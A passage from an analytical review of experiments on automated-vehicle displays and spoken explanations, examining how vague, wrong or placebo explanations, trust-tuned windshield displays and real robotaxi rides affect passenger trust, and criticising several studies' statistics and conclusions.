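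The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for the 2023 experiment. People who saw no predictions rated the steering lower than people who did, which would mean they undertrusted the car. More likely, the busy icons used in 2022 made a poor impression and the tidy lines used in 2023 made a good one.

Experimenters could test how accurate people's trust is by asking a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of the last 20 pedestrians the car detected, and comparing the answers with the software's log. The first Ulm study came close with its question about the car's detection range, which people answered about equally well with and without colours. The study therefore found no sign of overtrust on the only measure that could have revealed it.

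### Vague and detailed explanations

Errors in a real network's output are hard to control, and the display in Woide's experiment showed no phantom vehicles or other mistakes. Errors in spoken explanations are easier to control because researchers can decide in advance which sentences will be wrong.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each took three automated rides of about four to five minutes through a simulated city, during which the car announced what it had detected and why it was acting. On one ride, the explanations were vague enough to hide almost any classification error. The car called every pedestrian a "road user", everything from a bicycle to a van a "vehicle", and a red light a "traffic sign". The other two rides had detailed explanations. On one of these, one of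 the 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, with errors such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying that a green traffic light was switched off.

None of these errors affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Participants could not take over, but they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

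| Average | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt significantly less safe when half of the detailed explanations were wrong (p = 0.017). They were also more anxious and pressed the button more often. Their wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the detailed ride with many errors, not between the two detailed rides.

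This study comes closer than most to testing calibration, because its detailed explanations came from two versions of the car, one much worse at recognition than the other, and participants noticed the difference. Vague explanations would have sounded the same in both versions, so a passenger who heard only "vehicle ahead on my lane" would probably feel about as safe with the worse one. One participant made a similar point, saying that general wording made the car seem to understand its surroundings better because its explanations were correct.

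If people were rating the ride itself, the lower ratings were inaccurate, because the ride with 12 errors was as safe as the others. But a real car that mistook green lights for broken ones this often would eventually do something dangerous, so a passenger who felt less safe in it would be right about the car even if nothing happened on that ride. In the comments, some people wrote that the errors made them trust the car's judgement less, while others praised it for stopping for the right obstacle even if it used the wrong name.

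The size of the effect is uncertain because each kind of explanation had its own route, and some of the differences may be due to the streets. Five people complained of aggressive manoeuvres on the ride with many errors, compared with one on the vague ride. The route with many errors may have been harder, or hearing wrong explanations may have made the driving seem rougher. No ride had detailed explanations without errors, so the experiment also can't isolate the effect of the single mistake.

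*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) said in its preprint abstract that hiding errors behind vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. The difference between the vague ride and the ride with a single error was 0.04 points and not significant. The published version corrects this, but its discussion still says that passengers prefer specific explanations when recognition is nearly perfect. The safety and anxiety ratings don't support that either, since they were practically the same on both rides.

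### Wrong explanations of identical driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, avoided the problem with the routes by showing people the same driving with different explanations. Their 232 participants, mostly young and many of them students, watched clips of 10 to 30 seconds from simulated rides. The car explained itself in text on the dashboard and in a synthetic voice. Each person saw nine situations three times, once with each of these kinds of explanation:

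- Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The researchers designed the car to drive lawfully and well in all 27 situations, but dropped three after finding small faults in its driving.

| Average | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
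|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the columns are significant (p < 0.001). People unsurprisingly disliked wrong explanations, but they also rated the driving lower, even though they had just seen the car drive equally well in all three versions. Their confidence in the driving fell by nearly half.

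Wrong actions that would have caused a crash if the car had carried them out, such as turning into traffic, lowered confidence in the driving by 0.45 points more than those that would only have led to a wrong turn. The difference in how comfortable people felt relying on the car was not significant (p = 0.07), although Kaufman and colleagues write in their discussion that people felt far less comfortable in the dangerous cases.

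People treated a false statement as information about the car, as the argument for calibration requires, but whether they were right to lose confidence depends on what produces the statements. If they come from the software that steers, something is seriously wrong with a car that announces a merge while braking, and losing confidence in it is sensible. If a separate language model writes them, the driving may be excellent and the loss of confidence a mistake. An occupant cannot tell which is the case. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators to reassure riders that the car can drive well even if its explanations fail, but they point out that this could mislead people if the driving and explanation systems are in fact connected.

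People's general trust in automated vehicles was about the same after the experiment as before, apart from a lower rating for understanding why such vehicles make their decisions. Their doubts seem to have been mostly about the car in the clip rather than the technology as a whole.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. Participants watched the same clip three times with only the explanation changing, so they could guess what the study was about, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have influenced the ratings. Every clip included explanations, so the study can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Because the study was online, participants could also say they would take control without any consequences.

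Still, a single wrong sentence lowered almost every measure in this study, whereas errors in the coloured overlays on people's own videos left average trust unchanged. The reason may be that an occupant can easily see when a single spoken claim is false, while an overlay labels dozens of things at once, most of them correctly, so a shop-window dummy marked in red is easy to overlook or forgive. If so, speech would be the better way to expose a vehicle's errors, although a manufacturer might well prefer visual displays because errors in them do less damage to trust. Nobody seems to have tested the same errors in both forms.

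### Explanations without information

An explanation can also raise trust without telling people anything. Researchers use the term "placebo explanations" for sentences like "Stopping because the car needs to stop", which are phrased as reasons but give none. If these raise trust as much as real explanations do, some of the trust that displays produce may come from seeing any explanation, regardless of its content.

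*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on two of the three simulator rides, concludes that vague and specific explanations had "similar positive effects" on safety and anxiety. But the study had no ride without explanations and none with placebo explanations, so it has no baseline to show whether both kinds helped or neither did. Omeiza and colleagues say they left out a ride without explanations because previous work had found that even placebo explanations have positive effects on people, so the benefit of having some explanation was already known. That finding is a reason to include both of the missing rides.

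Their vague explanations were close to placebos. For example, "Stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" leaves out what the sign is and what it shows. People felt as safe with these explanations as with detailed ones that were nearly always right, even though they noticed the vagueness. Six comments called the explanations unintelligible and five called them vague.

A placebo display is the extreme case of the reassuring graphics in the example of the two cars. It raises trust by the same amount whatever the car can do, so it leaves people no better at telling a good car from a bad one. An experiment could test for this by showing one group no display, a second group the real detections, and a third group equally attractive graphics that carry no information about the street, such as a pulsing ring around the car. If the last two groups trust the car equally, the detections themselves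 have added nothing to trust. They could still help people catch mistakes, but that would need a separate test.

### Tuning a display to raise trust

A method that searches for the highest trust ratings deserves some suspicion if those ratings can rise without becoming more accurate. *OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the adjustable windshield display of 2026. An algorithm repeatedly proposes new settings based on a person's ratings. Each round consists of a 33-second simulated ride and a questionnaire.

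The technique, Bayesian optimisation, keeps a statistical model of how the settings affect a person's ratings and updates it after each ride. It then tries settings that are predicted to do well or whose effects are still uncertain. The six goals are high trust, perceived safety, predictability, acceptance and visual appeal, and low mental load. One design may be the most trusted and another the least mentally demanding, so the result is a set of designs called the Pareto front. A design belongs to this set if no other design is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

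An online experiment with 117 people tested designs tuned in this way against no display, the average of eight experts' designs, and designs people had made for themselves. Tuning that started from random settings led to an average trust of 3.94 out of 5, against 3.04 for the experts' design. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to +3, was 1.32, against −0.25 for the experts' design and −0.70 for people's own.

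However, the tuned designs were significantly better than no display only on predictability (4.03 versus 3.08 out of 5). So the experiment doesn't show that a display tuned to raise trust leads to more trust than no display. Jansen and colleagues also write in the abstract that tuning significantly improved acceptance, but the test for acceptance was not significant (p = 0.073).

The comparison also favoured the tuned designs. Jansen and colleagues used all the ratings on each person's Pareto front, which are by definition among the best that person gave in 10 or 15 rides. People in the other groups rated only one design, and that rating counted whether it was high or low. If someone's trust ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of 15 will typically be about 0.9 points above their average. The advantage in this study is smaller, because a design can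 be on the front for its looks or low mental load rather than for trust. But some of the gain would have appeared even if the settings had made no difference.

A more basic problem is that none of the six goals concerns accuracy. The algorithm aims to raise trust to 5 out of 5 however reliable the car is, and it stops early if someone gives the best possible rating on everything, which 12 people did. In the experiment, the graphics worked perfectly and the car never failed, so high trust may have been appropriate. But if the car often missed pedestrians, a design that coloured everyone the car had detected would make the misses visible and might score 2.8 for trust, while one that showed only a tidy path might score 3.9. The algorithm would then favour the second design, even though it hides the misses.

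The results hint at this. Many of the graphics were switched off in the tuned designs, most often when tuning had started from random settings. One participant felt more comfortable "not really seeing much of what the 'car' was 'thinking'". That could simply be a sensible dislike of clutter. Having fewer graphics may not matter for a passenger, but it would give a supervising driver fewer ways to check the car.

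A designer could add accuracy as a seventh goal. Some of the rides would need to include planted mistakes, and the algorithm could then score each design by

trust after rides without mistakes − trust after rides with mistakes

A design that raises trust equally in good and bad cars would get no credit. The Pareto front would then show how much comfort people have to give up for a display that helps them notice a bad car, so the designer could at least choose knowingly. This test would need more rides and some way to keep people from learning to expect mistakes.

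### Three days of tuning

Colley and colleagues tested the same method over three days in 2026 with 74 participants. After the first day, the algorithm ran one more round of adjustments to the display each day for some participants, while the others kept the design they had. Among those whose displays were still being adjusted, average trust rose from 4.3 on the first day to 4.5 on the second and 4.7 on the third, close to the top of the scale.

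They conclude that continued tuning improved every rating of the display, but the tests don't quite support this for trust. Averaged over all three days, trust was significantly higher in the group with continued tuning, but that average includes the first day, before the groups were treated differently. The change in trust over time did not differ significantly between the two groups, though the changes in perceived safety, mental load, usefulness, visual appeal and satisfaction did.

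In the group without further tuning, ratings of the display's usefulness and looks fell over the three days, although the display had not changed. People may have got bored with it, and a display that changed a little every day may have stayed interesting. Colley and colleagues accept that part of the benefit probably reflects novelty and repeated exposure, since perceived safety and mental load changed mainly between the first and second days. Trust rose more steadily, but the simulated car was no better on the third day than on the first, so the rise made trust more accurate only if people had trusted the car too little at first.

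Both papers also cite the 2022 Ulm experiment as evidence that showing the planned path raises trust, but trust in that experiment was lower when the path was shown. Their summaries make the evidence seem more consistent than it is.

In 2025 the researchers noted that half a minute is a short time to learn what an automated vehicle can and can't do, and that changes to a display must not make driving less safe. In 2026 they wrote that all their measures were subjective and that they had not tested safety, situation awareness or takeovers. They warn that a tuned display could change how people monitor the car, and that changing it repeatedly carries risks once a driver is used to a layout. For example, a driver who has learned to look for a pedestrian shown in red before each crossing could be worse off if the algorithm suddenly makes the pedestrian fainter because fainter colours got better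 ratings.

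## Evidence from repeated exposure and real rides

Most experiments on these displays gave each person one short film or simulator ride. A regular taxi passenger may see the same screen a hundred times, while also feeling a real car brake hard. Some studies have repeated the rides and others have used real roads, but very few seem to have done both and also compared rides with and without a display.

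### Six rides over three days

In their 2025 study, Jansen and colleagues had 50 people in the United States watch six eight-minute films online over three days. The researchers presented the films as rides in an automated vehicle. Each morning's film followed a 2.5-kilometre route through Ulm, and each evening's film followed it back, like a commute. The graphics used the same colours and pedestrian icons as the team's earlier films.

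Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. By the third day, perceived safety had risen from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3, and participants found the car more predictable. Mental workload and situation awareness did not change significantly.

Trust rose by half a point, but everyone saw the display on every ride, so the study can't show that the display caused the rise. A second group watching the same films without graphics would have provided a comparison. A smaller rise in that group would suggest that the display increased trust, an equal rise that it had no effect, and a larger rise that it reduced the gain. A reduced gain is plausible, because ten of the 25 people who left comments complained about errors, such as a statue marked as a person.

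The rise could also have come from participants sitting through repeated rides without an accident, learning the route and getting used to the colours. They all watched the films in the same order, so the traffic on the third day may have been easier. Jansen and colleagues mention a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed stable over five days. That study didn't test uncertainty displays, but it differs from the Ulm study in too many other ways to credit the display with the difference in results.

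Jansen and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may explain anecdotal reports of loyal Waymo customers. A long run of uneventful trips could also explain that loyalty, even if the screen had no effect.

They also write that the display brought people's expectations into line with what the technology can do, but they didn't compare trust with the networks' performance on these films. The statistical tests don't support two of their other conclusions. They say in the discussion that people's ratings of vehicle detection rose significantly over time, but the change across days was not significant (p = 0.062). They also say that acceptance improved, although neither usefulness nor satisfaction, the two halves of the acceptance questionnaire, changed significantly. In the abstract they highlight higher ratings in the evenings, but for trust the difference was 0.04 points.

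### Real roads with a hidden driver

Researchers who want to run studies in real traffic often use a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person drives while the passenger believes the car is driving itself. The passenger feels real braking, and nobody has to ride in an unproven vehicle.

The 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, which favoured showing the car's perception, was of this kind. It tested displays that were either always on or shown only in risky traffic. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that its participants preferred explanations in risky situations to constant ones. In their abstract, Kim and colleagues claim only that an estimate of traffic risk could control when the displays appear, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed with information. If a display is easy to read, there may be little reason to turn it off.

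In *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, Kim and Kim (2025) conclude from on-road work that passengers need to understand what the vehicle is doing rather than why. They cite the finding that displays of what the vehicle perceived worked better than attention heat maps. But heat maps don't give reasons, so passengers could dislike them and still want to know why the car is waiting.

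*Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Flohr, 2023) also used a hidden driver, to try out an augmented-reality windshield with live object detection. Flohr's software had to find objects while the car was moving, unlike the software behind the Ulm films. The study was partly a test of whether this set-up suits early design work, when a working automated vehicle isn't available.

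Jansen, Britten and Colley (2026) built MIRAGE, an open-source tool that changes the view from a real vehicle as it drives. Its 15 effects include adding graphics and removing objects from the scene. Nine expert users tried it on the road and enjoyed it, but pointed out technical limitations. Their rides show that live overlays are feasible, though nine experts are too few to establish an effect on trust. Removing objects would be much riskier for a supervising driver than leaving them uncoloured, because the driver could no longer compare what the car detects with what is on the street.

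A hidden driver complicates studies of trust. If the display misses a cyclist, the driver still steers around the cyclist. Passengers may therefore notice errors that have no consequences, and their trust in the car partly reflects the hidden driver's careful driving.

In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) defend the method by citing an experiment by Pai and colleagues, which found no significant difference in how passengers perceived real automation and a hidden driver. This offers some reassurance that the two rides feel similar, but it doesn't prove that they do. It also doesn't resolve the problem of the cyclist, because a real automated car that failed to detect her might hit her.

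### Shuttles that drove themselves

A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used self-driving vehicles, a small shuttle and a converted Audi, with a safety operator on board as German law requires. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, describe eight studies and report 144 participants in real traffic. Their figures for the individual studies add up to 143, and 35 of those people watched film clips indoors, rode around a campus or cycled. The other 108 rode in an automated vehicle on public roads.

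Only two of the studies tested displays. In the first, 36 people rode a shuttle for about eight minutes through a 30 km/h zone, half of them with a visualization of the shuttle's driving data. Those who had it gave higher ratings for ease of use (p = 0.005), enjoyment (p = 0.005) and sense of control (p < 0.001), although they had no more actual control than the others.

The groups did not differ significantly on the other scales, which included trust, perceived safety and transparency. The team concludes that the visualization improved understanding of the shuttle's actions, but the transparency ratings don't support this conclusion.

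The display may still have affected trust. With 18 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the Ulm experiments on the planned path.

The second study compared two displays with 14 riders. One had a map and an indicator that the shuttle was driving autonomously, and the other showed only the speed and a lidar picture. Riders found the speed and lidar display easier to understand (p = 0.003) and rated the whole ride higher with it (p = 0.002). Schneider and colleagues hadn't expected this and suggest that technical trouble with the map display or a wish to please the researchers may explain it. With so few riders, one or two bad rides could have affected the results a lot. It also isn't clear whether the map display included the lidar picture, so riders may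 have preferred seeing the surroundings or simply seeing less information.

### Films and roads compared

*Exploring the Role of Predictability in Fostering Passenger Trust in Autonomous Ride-Hailing* (Yuan, 2025) presents a case study of Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, but its 19 participants sat in a static simulator with a 15-inch screen rather than in a real robotaxi. A tablet showed them a stylised map from above, a first-person view of the road, or the first-person view with spoken announcements such as "Slowing down due to traffic ahead".

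Yuan asked about mental demand, performance and ease of learning, and covered trust only in the interviews. Mental demand averaged 5.63 with the first-person view and 3.95 with the map, although the paper concludes that the first-person view reduced it. Demand was lowest, at 3.53, when the first-person view was combined with announcements. The study didn't test announcements with the map, so the first-person view may have contributed nothing to that lower score.

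| Study | Setting | Display | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Ulm study (2021) | One film of a real street | Coloured objects | Situation awareness score higher, trust unchanged |
| Jansen and colleagues (2025) | Six films over three days | Coloured objects, icons for pedestrians | Trust rose over time, but no group without the display |
| Yuan (2025) | Static simulator | Map or road view, with or without speech | Mental demand lowest with speech |
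| Kim and colleagues (2023) | Real road, hidden driver | Perception, attention or both | Trust, safety and situation awareness ratings higher with perception |
| Schneider and colleagues (2026), first study | Real road, automated shuttle | Driving data | Sense of control higher, no significant difference in trust |

People generally liked to see something of what the vehicle was doing, both in the road studies and in the films. Results on trust were as mixed on the road as in the films. One road study found an increase, and the other's result was too imprecise to interpret. Neither road study tested the planned path by itself, so their results don't explain why showing it lowered trust in one Ulm film and raised it in the other.

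Films also have advantages, because everyone sees the same street and researchers can show the vehicle missing a pedestrian without endangering anybody. On a real road, one rider may meet a crowd at a bus stop and the next an empty pavement, which makes their responses harder to compare.

A film lacks the physical experience of the ride. In the last Karlsruhe study, 32 people rode in the automated Audi while a belt measured their breathing. For each rider, the researchers marked the ten places on the route where they breathed fastest. In faster traffic, the places that several riders shared included a lane change in which the car came closer to the kerb than usual, which was among the ten for six riders. Someone watching the same lane change at a desk might hardly notice it.

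Riders in Karlsruhe also knew that a trained safety operator could take over at any moment, which may have raised everyone's trust and left less room for the display to increase it. Robotaxi passengers usually ride without an operator on board.

### What riders ask when the car behaves oddly

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. They also took 22 rides themselves. They had no comparison group of riders without a screen, so they can't measure how the screens affected trust. But their interviews and diaries describe real breakdowns, which experiments rarely include.

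One rider's robotaxi met another at a turn, and both stopped for perhaps ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing, correctly, that there was a car ahead, which was why his taxi had stopped. But neither this message nor a highlight on the other car would have shown him that the two cars were probably waiting for each other, or how the wait would end.

Another rider saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know what it meant. She said a more nervous person might have found it quite scary. The message was a kind of uncertainty display, but it didn't show whether the car could still drive safely. A third rider complained that her taxi always used the same sentence about traffic being a bit complex. A message that never changes gives passengers hardly more information than the placebo explanations that some researchers worry about.

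On one of the researchers' own rides, the car drove so slowly that the passenger panicked and wanted to get out. No emergency button was clearly visible, but the researcher eventually found a telephone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong.

Most interviewees wanted explanations for unusual events such as sudden stops, hard braking and long waits. Some also wanted to know how many minutes a wait would last, and one wanted the car to offer a different route. A few wanted announcements for routine lane changes and acceleration too.

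*TimelyTale* provides similar evidence from real roads. Kim and colleagues drove passengers and recorded when they wanted an explanation, along with data on the surroundings, the car's motion and the passengers' bodily signals. The car's motion and the bodily signals were the most useful for predicting these moments. A display could therefore time its explanations by what the passenger feels rather than by how many objects the car has detected.

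Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which explanations before an action built more trust than explanations afterwards. But in an emergency, such as a child running into the road, the car has to brake before anyone could read an explanation, so the explanation has to come afterwards.

Riders may not want an explanation at every dangerous moment. In research by Shen and colleagues, cited by Atakishiyev and colleagues, people favoured explanations in near-crashes and emergencies. In an experiment by Ha and colleagues, cited by Jansen and colleagues, people preferred no explanation in high-risk scenes. These findings may be about different things, since someone can want to know the reason for a near miss but not want to read it while the car is swerving.

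Explanations may also not be enough. Schneider, whose Stuttgart experiment included the teal path line, found in three experiments that they benefited first-time passengers. A fourth experiment, on failures that were not critical, showed their limits, and he concludes that such situations need other approaches. When the two taxis got stuck at the turn, for example, a clearer message might have calmed the rider, but he needed somebody to move one of the cars.

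### Whether interest fades

Each day, Jansen and colleagues asked participants whether they would like to use the visualizations frequently. The answers differed significantly across the three days overall (p = 0.04), but no two days differed significantly in follow-up tests. The paper gives no daily averages, so it isn't clear whether interest rose or fell. In the 2026 follow-up on tuned displays, ratings of usefulness and looks fell when the design stayed the same.

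Three days are too few to say much about a daily commuter. Deng and He's most frequent riders have more experience, including one man who had taken more than 100 trips. At first he worried that the car might run out of power or lose its signal. He said he relaxed because neither happened, not because of anything on the screen, which is another reason to doubt that the display caused the rise in the three-day study.

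But the same man still wanted the car to explain any sudden stop. The woman who complained about the repeated sentence had taken 67 trips, and another rider, with 20 to 30 trips, wanted a reason for hard braking. Familiarity seems to have reduced these riders' need for reassurance but not their need for explanations of unusual events. The interviews probably overstate the demand for explanations, because Deng and He asked people what they would improve, which invites requests for more features.

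Taxi companies could answer the question with data they may already have. Waymo's riders can dim the screen with Calm Mode, and Tesla's can swipe away the Cybercab's camera images, so both companies could count how many riders do this on their first, tenth and fiftieth trips. They would have to separate ordinary trips from those with a hard stop, because riders who usually ignore the screen may still look at it when the car brakes hard.
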